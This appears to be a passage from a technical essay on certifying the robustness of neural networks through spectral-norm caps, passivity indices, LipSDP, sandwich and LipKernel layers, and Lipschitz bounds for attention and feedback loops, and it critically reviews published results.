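Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, raised the accuracy of the unregularized network to 57.3% at ε = 0.4 and that of the best capped network to 64.3%. Adversarial training alone added more than the caps alone, and combining them worked better than either. Rahnama and colleagues compare their result at ε = 0.1, at least 73%, with the 62% that Farzan Farnia and colleagues had reported for spectral normalization with adversarial training. However, Rahnama's unregularized network reached 74.1% in the same test after adversarial training,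 so the caps cannot explain the improvement over Farnia's result.

Several of the weaker baselines failed to train. The unregularized AlexNet adversarially trained with FGM and the weight-decay version adversarially trained with PGD both scored 10.0% at every attack strength, the same as guessing among ten classes. A large lead over these networks is therefore not evidence of robustness.

The gains on the other datasets were smaller. On SVHN, the capped residual networks scored up to 48.8% under PGD at ε = 0.4, compared with 43.1% without regularization and 45.5% with weight decay. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best capped network scored 93.4%, compared with 90.1% for the best weight-decay network. FGM and PGD produced almost identical results on MNIST, which suggests that the networks are nearly linear over such small perturbations and that PGD's extra steps help the attacker little.

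For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the results cover only the one-step FGM attack. The best capped network scored 61% at ε = 0.1 and 38% at ε = 0.4, while the unregularized network scored 57% and 34%. The gap was four points at both attack strengths, so the capped network may just have been the better classifier to begin with.

It is also unclear which caps produced the ImageNet results. Only one of the three index pairs in the results table, (0.95, 0.26), appears among the ResNet50 designs in the appendix. In that design, the first layer has indices (0.93, 0.27) and a cap of 2.0, but the paper's formula allows at most 1.74 for those indices.

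### Separate caps or a smaller product

For CIFAR-10, Rahnama and colleagues trained nine regularized AlexNets with different spectral-norm limits. Multiplying the five limits in each network gives its guaranteed gain, provided that training kept every norm below its limit. The table lists accuracy under 100-step PGD for the networks, which were trained without adversarial training.

| Caps, from first layer to last | Product of caps | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.4 |
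|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 73.0% | 36.7% |
| 2.52, 2.52, 2.52, 2.52, 2.02 | 81 | 74.3% | 41.5% |
| 2.0 in every layer | 32 | 71.7% | 50.0% |
| 2.02, 2.02, 2.02, 2.02, 1.76 | 29 | 73.1% | 50.4% |
| 1.76, 2.46, 2.46, 2.46, 1.01 | 26 | 72.0% | 51.0% |
| 1.49, 1.49, 1.49, 2.12, 3.14 | 22 | 72.0% | 52.0% |
| 1.59, 1.89, 1.62, 1.62, 2.81 | 22 | 72.2% | 52.3% |
| 1.59, 1.89, 2.52, 1.62, 1.80 | 22 | 72.1% | 52.2% |
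| 1.6 in every layer | 10 | 66.5% | 52.2% |
| 1.0 in every layer | 1 | 43.7% | 41.9% |

As the product falls from 81 to 22, accuracy at ε = 0.4 rises steadily. Below 22, the limits start to impair classification even without an attack. With a cap of 1.0 in every layer, the attack barely affects accuracy, but the network classifies only 44% of unperturbed images correctly.

The most informative comparison is among the three networks with a product of 22, whose last-layer caps are 3.14, 2.81 and 1.80. Their accuracies differ by at most 0.3 points, well within the sampling error for 10,000 test images. If the last layer had the special influence on robustness that Rahnama and colleagues infer from Theorem 4, changing its cap this much should have visibly changed the accuracy. The product of norms, which treats all layers alike, fits the results better.

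Rahnama and colleagues conclude that separate caps work better than a uniform one. At ε = 0.4, their separately capped networks scored about two points higher than the network with a uniform cap of 2.0, with the same clean accuracy of 74%. But the product of the caps was also larger in the uniform network, 32 instead of 22. The experiments do not include a uniform cap of about 1.86, which would have matched the product and made the comparison fair. Each accuracy is also a single figure, with no spread over repeated training runs. The results support the claim that limiting the layers' norms helped against these attacks, but they give little reason to choose the limits using passivity indices.

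### The table of output bounds

Rahnama and colleagues offer more direct evidence for their theory in a table that compares measured output changes with a theoretical bound. The bound comes from Corollary 2, which states that a network with overall indices δ and ν, both positive, satisfies

|Δy| ≤ √c · ε, where c = 1/δ² + 2ν/δ.

Any network that really had these indices would satisfy this bound, and the paper's introduction gives the same formula. The table's entries, however, equal √(c·ε), with ε inside the square root, which makes them larger than the bound when ε is below 1.

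The first MNIST network in the table has δ = 0.89 and ν = 0.28, so c is 1.262 + 0.629 = 1.892 and √c is 1.375. At ε = 0.1, the corollary allows an output change of 0.1 × 1.375 = 0.138. The printed bound is √(0.1 × 1.892) = 0.435, and the measured average is 0.244. The network's three spectral-norm caps of 1.83 have a product of 6.13, and the last column below shows the resulting guarantee.

| ε | Measured mean change | Corollary 2, √c·ε | Printed bound, √(c·ε) | Product of caps times ε |
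|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.244 | 0.138 | 0.435 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.490 | 0.275 | 0.615 | 1.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.736 | 0.413 | 0.753 | 1.84 |

The measured mean exceeds the corollary's bound in all three rows and for the other two networks in the paper's table, so in each case at least some images violate the bound. The printed bounds for those two networks also match √(c·ε) to within 0.003.

The paper describes ε as the norm of the attack, and the measurements are consistent with that. If ε were instead the squared norm of the perturbation, √(c·ε) would be the right formula and the table might be correct. But tripling ε would then multiply the perturbation's norm by only 1.73, and the response of a nearly linear network would grow by about the same factor. The measured change grew by a factor of 3.02, from 0.244 to 0.736.

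Alternatively, ε could be the largest change to any single pixel. The perturbation's norm could then be as large as 28ε for an MNIST image, and the corollary would allow a change of 3.85 at ε = 0.1, far more than the measured one. But that bound would also be proportional to ε, so the printed values would still be wrong, and this interpretation would contradict the paper's description of the attacks as Euclidean. The measured outputs cannot be probabilities, because two probability vectors are never more than √2 apart and the unregularized network's outputs moved by 3.641 on average at ε = 0.3.

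On the most natural reading, the measurements confirm that the trained networks do not have their assigned indices. The misplaced ε also explains why, as Rahnama and colleagues noticed, the output changes get closer to the bound as the attack grows. The measured changes grow in proportion to ε, but the printed bounds grow only in proportion to its square root, so the changes must eventually exceed the bounds. For the network above, this would happen at ε ≈ 0.31, just beyond the end of the table.

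Rahnama and colleagues still call the bounds "empirically tight" in the abstract of the CVPR version. Two years later, Aquino and colleagues, including Rahnama, wrote that an earlier passivity approach to robust networks, apparently this one, lacked a certificate.

The ordinary product of norms does exceed the measurements. For the network above it is about 2.5 times the measured mean, which is reasonably tight for a bound that must also hold for the worst image. The second network in the paper's table has caps with a product of 4.42, about 2.2 times its measured response per unit of ε. The third has the indices (1.1, 0.22), which do not appear in the paper's list of MNIST designs.

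Training with a cap also made the network's responses much smaller. At ε = 0.1, the unregularized network's output moved by 1.233 on average, about five times as far as the first capped network's and seven times as far as the third's. Not all of this reduction counts as robustness. Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by five would also cut every response fivefold, but it would shrink the gaps between the class scores by the same factor, so the network would assign the same labels as before under every attack. The accuracy figures are therefore better evidence of robustness.

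### Carlini–Wagner attacks and later tests

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced a stronger family of attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). The attacks succeeded every time against defensive distillation, which had cut earlier attacks' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. Their Euclidean attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, without a fixed ε. It minimizes the perturbation's size plus a constant times a term that gets smaller as the network gets closer to misclassifying the input.

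Rahnama and colleagues ran the attack for up to 500 iterations with two settings. With a learning rate of 0.001 and an initial constant of 0.01, the capped AlexNets kept between 30.2% and 33.5% accuracy, compared with 26.5% for the unregularized one. On MNIST, two capped networks scored about 47% and the third 37.5%, slightly less than the unregularized network's 38.2%. Since the attack may use a perturbation of any size, an attacker who searches long enough should be able to change nearly every label. The remaining accuracy therefore depends as much on where the search stopped as on the network, and Rahnama and colleagues do not report the sizes of the perturbations they found.

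The other setting used a learning rate of 0.0001 and an initial constant of 0, and all the scores were much higher. The capped AlexNets scored 74.0% to 78.7% and the unregularized one 71.7%. The corresponding MNIST scores were 95.1% to 97.5% and 93.4%. With a constant of 0, the attack's objective gives no weight to changing the label, so these scores are close to plain test accuracy unless the software later raised the constant. The result for the AlexNet with a cap of 1.0 in every layer is consistent with this, since it scored 44.1% under the attack and 44% on clean images.

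Independent evidence on norm limits is less encouraging. In *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, Liang and Huang (2020) trained four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 with several methods for keeping layer norms small. They did not test the passivity-based caps, but one of their methods, singular value clipping, also limits each layer's spectral norm directly. They tested robustness with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks that needs no tuning, and limited the change to each pixel value instead of the Euclidean norm of the whole change.

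Almost none of the norm-limited networks' answers stayed correct when each input value could change by up to 4/255 or 8/255. This does not contradict the earlier results, because a change of 4/255 to every value has a Euclidean norm of 0.87, more than twice the largest ε in the 2020 study. Changes of up to 1/255 have a norm of at most 0.22, which is within the range tested in 2020, and under these changes limiting the norms had mixed effects. Clipping singular values at 1.5 raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 37.0% to 43.2%, but lowered VGG-11's from 60.2% to 54.1% and RegNetX's from 34.8% to 29.0%.

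Liang and Huang also measured the layers of adversarially trained networks, which were much more robust, and found norms as large as those of ordinary networks or larger. They suggest that limiting the norms can reduce robustness by leaving the network less freedom to become insensitive near the data. A network with large norms can still be robust because it needs small responses only around the images it is likely to receive, and because weights in different layers can partly cancel. Small norms guarantee robustness only when their product is small compared with the gaps between the class scores. There is no evidence of gaps that wide for any of the networks in the table above with a product of 22 or more.

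## Networks built from dissipative layers

A tighter bound than the product of layer norms requires an inequality that contains several weight matrices at once. The single-layer test already contains the parts needed to build one, which are the slope inequality for each unit's activation and a freely chosen non-negative multiplier for each of these inequalities.

### One matrix inequality for the whole network

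Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP on this basis. Take a network with one hidden layer, f(u) = W₂φ(W₁u + b₁) + b₂, whose activation slopes lie between 0 and 1, and write Δz for the change in the hidden layer's output. For every diagonal matrix Λ with non-negative entries,

2ΔzᵀΛ(W₁Δu − Δz) ≥ 0.

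The gain is at most γ if γ²|Δu|² − |W₂Δz|² is at least as large as the left-hand side for all vectors Δu and Δz. That is true exactly when the matrix

[ −γ²I, W₁ᵀΛ ; ΛW₁, W₂ᵀW₂ − 2Λ ]

has no positive eigenvalue. For given weights, the matrix is linear in γ² and Λ, so a solver can find the smallest γ² for which some Λ works.

The function f(u) = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) = |u| shows what this gains. Here W₁ is the column (1, −1) and W₂ the row (1, 1). Each has a spectral norm of √2, so the product of norms gives 2. With Λ = I and γ = 1, the matrix is

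[ −1, 1, −1 ; 1, −1, 1 ; −1, 1, −1 ],

and its quadratic form is −(Δu − Δz₁ + Δz₂)², which is never positive. The matrix inequality therefore proves a gain of 1, the true value. Because ReLU's slopes are never negative, the two units' changes never have the same sign and cannot add up to 2Δu.

The inequality is not always exact. Reversing the sign of the second output weight gives ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, which also has a gain of 1, but the smallest γ that LipSDP can prove is 2. Biases cancel when outputs are subtracted, so the matrix is the same if each unit has a bias of 1, and its bound must also hold for ReLU(u + 1) − ReLU(1 − u). Both units of that function are active near zero, where its slope is 2.

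For deeper networks, the method adds the inequalities of all hidden layers, each with its own Λ. Slopes of 1 everywhere are consistent with these inequalities, so the bound cannot be lower than the spectral norm of the product of the weight matrices. Fazlyab and colleagues treat that norm as a lower bound on the true gain, which is wrong in general, since the norm is 2 for the identity function above, whose gain is 1. The norm is still useful for judging LipSDP's bounds, which came close to it for classifiers with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, so no method that ignores biases could have done much better.

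They also found that networks with leaky ReLU had larger LipSDP bounds than networks of the same shape with ReLU, which counts against the idea that leaky ReLU's positive input index makes a network more robust. Their MNIST networks trained to resist perturbations had lower bounds than ordinary ones. Liang and Huang, who studied larger networks on another dataset, found no such drop in the norms of individual layers. Together, these findings fit Liang and Huang's suggestion that weights in different layers partly cancel.

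### A correction to the allowed weights

The original paper has three versions of the method. LipSDP-Layer uses one weight per layer, LipSDP-Neuron uses one per unit, and LipSDP-Network adds a weight for every pair of units. LipSDP-Network assumes that, because all units apply the same function, the difference between two units' responses also satisfies the slope limits.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, disproved this with two ReLU units. Let the pre-activations change from (−1.5, 0) to (0, 1), so that Δv = (1.5, 1) and Δz = (0, 1). The pairwise inequality requires

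2(Δz₁ − Δz₂)[(Δv₁ − Δv₂) − (Δz₁ − Δz₂)] ≥ 0,

but the left-hand side is 2 × (−1) × 1.5 = −3. (The paper prints −2, which leads to the same conclusion.) The units share a function but start from different points on it, as Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, explain, so equal input changes can produce unequal responses.

The error can make the bound meaningless. Pauli and colleagues' other example is f(u) = tanh(1 + u) + tanh(1 − u) − 0.5, which closely follows a cosine between −π/2 and π/2. In their notation, W₁ is the column (−1, −1) and W₂ is the row (−1, 1). If the pairwise matrix T = [1, −1 ; −1, 1] replaces Λ, then TW₁ = 0 and W₂ᵀW₂ = T, so the LipSDP matrix reduces to two diagonal blocks, −γ² and −T. This matrix has no positive eigenvalue even for γ = 0, so the method would wrongly certify that f is constant, although the slope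 of f reaches about 0.93.

In the tanh example, the norm of the product of the weight matrices is also 0, so agreement with that norm is no evidence that the pairwise version's bounds are accurate. Fazlyab and colleagues had reported that the bounds almost equaled the norm and had taken this as a sign of accuracy.

With a diagonal Λ, LipSDP gives the tanh network a gain bound of 1. The per-unit and per-layer versions are sound, and later work such as *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) restricts the theorem to diagonal weights for this reason. The 2026 review by Luo and colleagues still cites the original, disproved lemma for the set of allowed weights, so it is worth checking that Λ is diagonal when implementing the method.

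### Chaining weighted norms

The matrix in LipSDP grows with depth, but its only nonzero blocks are on the diagonal and between neighbouring layers. Such a matrix has no negative eigenvalues exactly when it is a sum of smaller overlapping matrices, one for each pair of neighbouring layers, that also have none. The network-wide test is therefore equivalent to a set of smaller tests, one per layer.

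The layer tests use a positive definite matrix Xₖ at the output of each layer k. Layer k must satisfy

ΔyᵀXₖΔy ≤ ΔuᵀXₖ₋₁Δu

for every pair of its inputs. This is incremental dissipativity with Q = −Xₖ, S = 0 and R = Xₖ₋₁. The output of layer k is the input of layer k + 1, and both layers measure it with the same Xₖ. Adding the inequalities cancels every hidden term, as the scalar multipliers did for gains, so only the two ends remain. Choosing X₀ = γ²I and the identity at the network's output leaves |Δy|² ≤ γ²|Δu|².

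Pauli and colleagues build LipKernel on this telescoping sum. A fully connected layer φ(Wu + b) satisfies its inequality if, for some diagonal Λ with positive entries, the matrix

[ Xₖ₋₁, −WᵀΛ ; −ΛW, 2Λ − Xₖ ]

has no negative eigenvalue. A final linear layer needs only Xₖ₋₁ − WᵀW to have none. Pooling and any other operation can join the chain if they satisfy an inequality of the same form. The matrices at the two ends are also open to choice, so a designer can demand more protection against some perturbations than others, or weight changes in some class scores more heavily.

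Capping each norm separately is the special case in which every Xₖ is a multiple of the identity. The best bound the chain can then give is the product of the spectral norms. An Xₖ of this form confines the hidden change to a ball, while a general Xₖ confines it to an ellipsoid, which can be long in directions that the next layer shrinks and short in those it amplifies.

In the network for |u|, the best X₁ is the 2 × 2 matrix of ones, for which ΔzᵀX₁Δz = (Δz₁ + Δz₂)². The first layer satisfies (Δz₁ + Δz₂)² ≤ Δu², and the last layer's output changes by exactly Δz₁ + Δz₂. This X₁ has a zero eigenvalue, but positive definite matrices can bring the bound as close to 1 as desired. Both weight matrices have norm √2, and dividing each by √2 to give it norm 1 would turn |u| into |u|/2.

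Pauli and colleagues make the same point with the tanh network, which has a certified gain of 1 although both its weight matrices have norm √2. With both norms held to 1, their best fit falls only from about 0.76 in the middle to 0.41 at the ends, while the cosine falls from 1 to 0. Fitting the cosine does not require a larger network or a looser cap, which are the usual responses to such a poor fit.

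### Weights that satisfy the inequality by construction

A bound computed after training may be large, but training under a prescribed bound is harder because the set of weights that satisfy it is not convex, so averaging the weights of two networks that satisfy the bound may produce one that violates it. Pauli and colleagues (2020) fix Λ in advance and alternate between ordinary training and a semidefinite program that moves a copy of the weights back within the bound. Every round requires solving this program, and according to Wang and Manchester, methods of this type become very slow at around 1,000 units.

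A direct parameterization avoids the problem. It computes the weights from other, unconstrained parameters by a formula whose output always satisfies the matrix inequality. Training adjusts those parameters with ordinary gradient steps, and the bound holds from beginning to end. The formula usually relies on the Cayley transform, which takes any square matrix Y and any matrix Z with the same number of columns, sets M = Y − Yᵀ + ZᵀZ, and returns

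U = (I + M)⁻¹(I − M) and V = 2Z(I + M)⁻¹.

U and V always satisfy UᵀU + VᵀV = I. If Z is a single number z, then Y drops out, leaving U = (1 − z²)/(1 + z²) and V = 2z/(1 + z²), a familiar way to describe points on the unit circle.

Wang and Manchester use the pair to build what they call a sandwich layer, because the activation sits between two matrices:

y = √2 UΨφ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Vᵀu + b).

Here Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, also learned. Every such layer has a gain of at most 1. To see this, let Δz be the change in the activation's output and set w = ΨΔz. The activation inequality with Λ = Ψ² becomes

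|w|² ≤ √2 (Vw)·Δu.

The layer's response is √2 Uw, and UᵀU = I − VᵀV, so

|Δy|² = 2|w|² − 2|Vw|² ≤ 2√2 (Vw)·Δu − 2|Vw|² ≤ |Δu|².

The last step rearranges the inequality |√2 Vw − Δu|² ≥ 0. The network for |u| is a sandwich layer with Ψ = I, U = (1, 1)/√2 and V = (1, −1)/√2.

When sandwich layers follow one another, the matrix at the end of one and the matrix at the start of the next merge into a single weight matrix,

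Wₖ = 2Ψₖ⁻¹VₖᵀUₖ₋₁Ψₖ₋₁,

and the result is an ordinary feedforward network. Wang and Manchester prove that the construction is complete. Every network that satisfies the LipSDP inequality with diagonal weights for a given bound has this form, so the parameterization excludes nothing that LipSDP could have certified. The bound itself is a setting that the user chooses, and scaling the first and last layers changes it from 1 to any other value. Revay, Wang and Manchester had earlier developed direct parameterizations for equilibrium networks and their recurrent versions, but those do not exploit the layer-by-layer structure and scale poorly to deep networks.

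A small test by Wang and Manchester shows the extra freedom. They fitted a square wave with networks of eight hidden layers, using several constructions with the same certified gain, and then searched for each network's steepest slope. Because a square wave jumps, a good fit should use all the steepness the certificate allows. The table gives the steepest slope found as a percentage of the certified gain.

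| Construction | Certified gain 1 | Certified gain 5 | Certified gain 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal weight matrices | 74.1% | 72.8% | 64.5% |
| AOL (nearly orthogonal, by rescaling) | 77.2% | 45.2% | 47.9% |
| SLL (residual layers) | 99.9% | 90.5% | 67.9% |
| Sandwich | 99.9% | 99.3% | 94.0% |

For the sandwich network with a certified gain of 1, the product of the spectral norms gave an upper bound of 65.9 on the gain.

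The advantage carried over to image classification. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, a sandwich network with 12 million parameters correctly classified 56.5% of clean images and 47.1% under AutoAttack with perturbations of norm up to 36/255. An SLL network with 118 million parameters scored 54.8% and 44.0%, and each training epoch took about five times as long. On CIFAR-10, SLL was slightly ahead, but it used 41 million parameters to the sandwich network's 3 million.

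### LipKernel and convolutions

The matrix that represents a convolution on an image is far too large for a Cayley transform. Wang and Manchester therefore work in the Fourier domain, where a convolution becomes a separate small matrix multiplication for each spatial frequency. This requires circular padding, which treats the left edge of the image as adjacent to the right edge. The trained layer also needs either a kernel as large as the image or a Fourier transform every time it is used.

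LipKernel computes the entries of an ordinary small kernel instead. For fully connected layers it uses the same formulas as the sandwich construction, arranged as a chain. Each layer receives a matrix L₋ from the layer before it, with Xₖ₋₁ = L₋ᵀL₋, and the first layer receives γI. From its free parameters the layer computes U, V and Ψ, and then its weights

W = √2 Ψ⁻¹VᵀL₋.

The layer passes L = √2 UΨ to the next layer, so Xₖ = LᵀL. With Λ = Ψ², the layer's inequality reduces to the condition that 2Ψ(I − UᵀU − VᵀV)Ψ is positive semidefinite. The Cayley transform makes this matrix zero, so the layer satisfies the inequality with no slack.

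For convolutional layers, Pauli and colleagues return to systems with memory. In one dimension, a convolution moves along a signal and combines the current entry with the previous r. It is a linear system whose state x stores those r entries:

x[i+1] = Ax[i] + Bu[i], v[i] = Cx[i] + Du[i] + b.

The matrices A and B only shift entries into and out of the memory, while C and D contain the kernel. The activation then gives y[i] = φ(v[i]). A storage function ΔxᵀPΔx, with P positive definite, takes up its original role, and the layer must satisfy

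Δx[i+1]ᵀPΔx[i+1] − Δx[i]ᵀPΔx[i] ≤ Δu[i]ᵀXₖ₋₁Δu[i] − Δy[i]ᵀXₖΔy[i].

Adding this over all positions gives the layer's weighted-norm inequality for the whole signal, because the memory starts empty and the final storage cannot be negative.

An image has two directions, so LipKernel uses the Roesser model, a state-space form with a separate state for each direction. One state stores recent pixels along a row. The other carries partly summed results from earlier rows. Each has its own storage matrix, P₂ for the pixels and P₁ for the partial sums. The construction then has three steps:

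1. Choose P₂ and P₁ so that the part of the matrix inequality without the activation holds. In one dimension, this amounts to a Lyapunov equation with an explicit solution, which *Lipschitz-bounded 1D convolutional neural networks using the Cayley transform* (2023) had already used. The solution is a finite sum because every stored entry leaves the memory after a few shifts. No general solution exists in two dimensions, but the pixel state evolves independently of the partial sums, so the method can solve for P₂ first and then for P₁.
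2. Leave all rows of the kernel except one as free parameters. For a 3 × 3 kernel, training sets two rows directly.
3. Compute the remaining row with a Cayley transform so that the full inequality holds, and pass the resulting Xₖ to the next layer.

Large free entries lead to a smaller Xₖ, which shrinks the next layer's weights, so the bound still holds. Average pooling only rescales Xₖ. Maximum pooling is nonlinear and requires Xₖ to be diagonal, which loses some of the directional information.

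After training, LipKernel's kernels are fixed, so the network runs as a standard convolutional network with zero padding. On a laptop, with random weights and varying numbers of channels and image sizes, LipKernel layers took from under 1 millisecond to about 100 milliseconds, while Sandwich and orthogonal layers in the Fourier domain took from about 10 milliseconds to over 10 seconds. Part of the difference arises because the Fourier-domain layers recompute matrix inverses at every use, and storing the inverses after training should narrow the gap. Without a faster implementation, these layers could be too slow for a controller that must react many times per second.

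Pauli and colleagues compared accuracy on MNIST, using 32 by 32 pixel images and networks with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They trained each network for 20 epochs and averaged the results over three initializations. Certified accuracy is the share of test images whose classification is correct and provably unchanged by any perturbation of norm ε. PGD is the multi-step attack that Rahnama and colleagues also used.

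| Construction | Certified gain | Clean accuracy | Certified, ε = 36/255 | Certified, ε = 108/255 | Under PGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.5% |
| Orthogonal | 1 | 94.6% | 92.9% | 88.3% | 83.7% |
| Sandwich | 1 | 97.3% | 96.3% | 93.8% | 90.5% |
| LipKernel | 1 | 96.6% | 95.6% | 92.6% | 88.3% |
| Orthogonal | 4 | 98.8% | 97.4% | 88.6% | 89.6% |
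| Sandwich | 4 | 99.3% | 98.4% | 93.6% | 92.5% |
| LipKernel | 4 | 98.9% | 97.5% | 91.3% | 88.6% |

Sandwich layers did better than LipKernel in every column, so the reasons to use LipKernel are its speed and flexibility. LipKernel may have done worse because the two-dimensional test, with its separate storage matrices, is sufficient but not necessary, and so excludes some networks that meet the bound. LipKernel clearly beat orthogonal layers at a certified gain of 1, but its lead shrank as the bound loosened, and at a gain of 4 the orthogonal network was more robust to PGD attacks.

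The PGD column may overstate robustness. The unconstrained network, whose gain is at least 222, still scored 61.9% at ε = 2 and 59.6% at ε = 3. An effective attack should lower accuracy much more when ε grows by half, so the attack probably got stuck on many images. The certified columns do not have this problem.

After adding average pooling, Pauli and colleagues compared LipKernel with AOL, which also runs as a standard convolution. At a certified gain of 1, LipKernel had 91.7% clean accuracy and AOL had 88.7%. At a certified gain of 2 and ε = 108/255, AOL had the higher certified accuracy, 80.4% against 77.8%. LipKernel's certificates were looser in this comparison. With a certified gain of 1, the steepest response they could find was 0.76 for the LipKernel network and 0.93 for the AOL network.

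### Cost and scale

LipSDP is slow on large networks. On Fazlyab and colleagues' nine-core computer, the per-unit version took 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for 3,000. For deep networks, they split the network into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds. This took about 12 minutes for 500 hidden layers of 100 units, but each split brought back the looseness that comes from multiplying bounds. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. Their method has a setting for tighter estimates, but *ECLipsE* notes that it is valid only at zero.

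*ECLipsE* itself goes through the network once, layer by layer. Starting from M₀ = I, it computes

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ΛᵢWᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀΛᵢ,

where Mᵢ plays the part of Xᵢ, and reads the gain bound off the last layer. The recursion is exact for any given Λᵢ. The approximation lies in choosing each Λᵢ greedily, by solving a small semidefinite program that looks only one layer ahead. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, gives all units in a layer the same weight, ignores the next layer when choosing it, and needs no semidefinite program. For |u|, ECLipsE finds the exact gain of 1, while ECLipsE-Fast gives √2 and the product of norms gives 2.

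For n hidden layers of m units, computation grows as n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. In tests on random networks with 80 units per layer and a 15-minute limit, the per-unit version of LipSDP failed at 30 layers and the per-layer version at 50. ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast still worked at 100 layers, and their bounds were close to LipSDP's where they could be compared. In tests on wider networks, with 50 layers and a 30-minute limit, ECLipsE failed at 300 units per layer, whereas ECLipsE-Fast handled 1,000 in under 16 seconds.

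*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) extends the approach by computing bounds for a limited region of inputs, where many activations have a narrower range of slopes. It offers accurate, fast and closed-form versions. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses these estimators to build stability tests for control loops, and notes that ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth.

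These methods have not replaced the product of norms for very large networks such as those in *LipNeXt*. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* concludes that methods based on LipSDP are still much less scalable. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* instead designs a network to be trained using the plain product and compares it mainly with semidefinite methods.

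### Attention layers

The constructions so far cover fully connected, convolutional and pooling layers. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain self-attention. A self-attention layer takes a sequence of vectors, one per token, applies a linear map to each, and replaces each with a weighted average of all the results. In the standard form, the weights are a softmax of dot products between tokens.

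*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that this layer has no finite gain over all inputs. The reason shows up with three tokens that are single numbers, 0, s and −s, and with all the linear maps set to 1. At first, token 1 gives equal weight to all three, and its output is 0. If token 1 moves slightly away from zero, its dot products with the other two move in opposite directions, so its average shifts from one towards the other. The rate of change of its output is

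(1 + 2s²)/3,

which is 67 for s = 10 and about 6,667 for s = 100. In general, the sensitivity grows with the variance of the other tokens, and nothing limits that variance. Since a positive output index implies a finite gain, standard self-attention has no positive output index over all inputs, whatever its input index.

One remedy is to limit the size of the inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that real inputs are always bounded, and relies on a result of Castin and colleagues that gives a finite bound on the gain when all tokens lie in a ball of radius r. The gain may still be large. In the three-token example, it is at least (1 + 2r²)/3 over such a ball.

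The other remedy is to change the layer so that attention weights depend on the distance between tokens instead of their dot product. Distant tokens then lose their influence. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) describes how a kernel that decays exponentially with squared distance gives a bound that does not depend on how far apart the inputs are. With weights proportional to exp(−|x − y|²), the rate of change in the three-token example never exceeds 1.65, however large s is.

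A layer with gain g fits into the telescoping chain with Xₖ₋₁ = g²xI and Xₖ = xI for some positive number x. Attention can therefore join a network of dissipative layers, but these matrices treat all directions alike, so the certificate can't benefit from differences between directions. For standard attention, the proof must also show that the tokens stay inside the assumed ball at every attention layer, for both clean and perturbed inputs.

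## Networks with memory and networks in feedback loops

For a feedforward classifier, a pair of passivity indices gives no better gain bound than the upper slope alone, because only the size of the response matters. In a feedback loop, the output returns to the input, and its direction determines whether it cancels a perturbation or adds to it. Suppose a machine's output y follows ẏ = −y + u, where ẏ is the rate of change of y, and the input u is the sum of an outside disturbance r and the signal from a controller with gain 2. If u = r − 2y, then ẏ = −3y + r, and a constant disturbance shifts the output by a third of the disturbance's size. If u = r + 2y, then ẏ = y + r, and even the smallest disturbance makes the output grow exponentially. Because the two controllers have the same gain, distinguishing them requires more than a condition on gains, such as a condition on passivity indices.

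### The feedback condition

Let system 1 be the plant (whatever the controller acts on) and system 2 a neural network. The standard loop is

u₁ = r₁ − y₂ and u₂ = r₂ + y₁.

Here r₁ disturbs the plant's input and r₂ is an error in the network's measurement, which could be an attacker's perturbation. Now compare two runs of the loop. Each system i has a storage function Vᵢ of the difference between its states in the two runs, and satisfies

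V̇ᵢ ≤ Δuᵢ·Δyᵢ − δᵢ|Δyᵢ|² − νᵢ|Δuᵢ|².

For a feedforward network, V₂ is zero. If r₁ and r₂ are the same in both runs, then Δu₁ = −Δy₂ and Δu₂ = Δy₁. Adding the two inequalities cancels the dot products and leaves

V̇₁ + V̇₂ ≤ −(ν₂ + δ₁)|Δy₁|² − (ν₁ + δ₂)|Δy₂|².

The stored difference therefore keeps falling while the outputs differ, provided that

ν₁ + δ₂ > 0 and ν₂ + δ₁ > 0.

If r₁ or r₂ differs between the runs, a few terms containing Δr remain. The squared terms outweigh them once the output differences are large, so the gain from r to y is finite. *Passivity Analysis and Passivation of Feedback Systems Using Passivity Indices*, by Zhu, Xia and Antsaklis, uses this addition to recover a stability theorem from Hassan Khalil's textbook. The paper states the theorem for single runs measured from zero, but the algebra is the same for differences between runs.

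A network component with δ = 1 and ν = −0.146, the indices of GELU, is safe in a feedback loop with any plant whose output index exceeds 0.146 and whose input index exceeds −1. One such plant is ẋ = −x + 5u with output y = x. The storage function x²/10 has the derivative x(−x + 5u)/5 = uy − 0.2y², so the plant has δ = 0.2 and ν = 0. Adding each system's input index to the other's output index gives 0 + 1 = 1 and −0.146 + 0.2 = 0.054, both positive. The small-gain theorem doesn't cover this loop, because the network's gain of 1.129 would require a plant gain below 0.89, and this plant's gain is 5.

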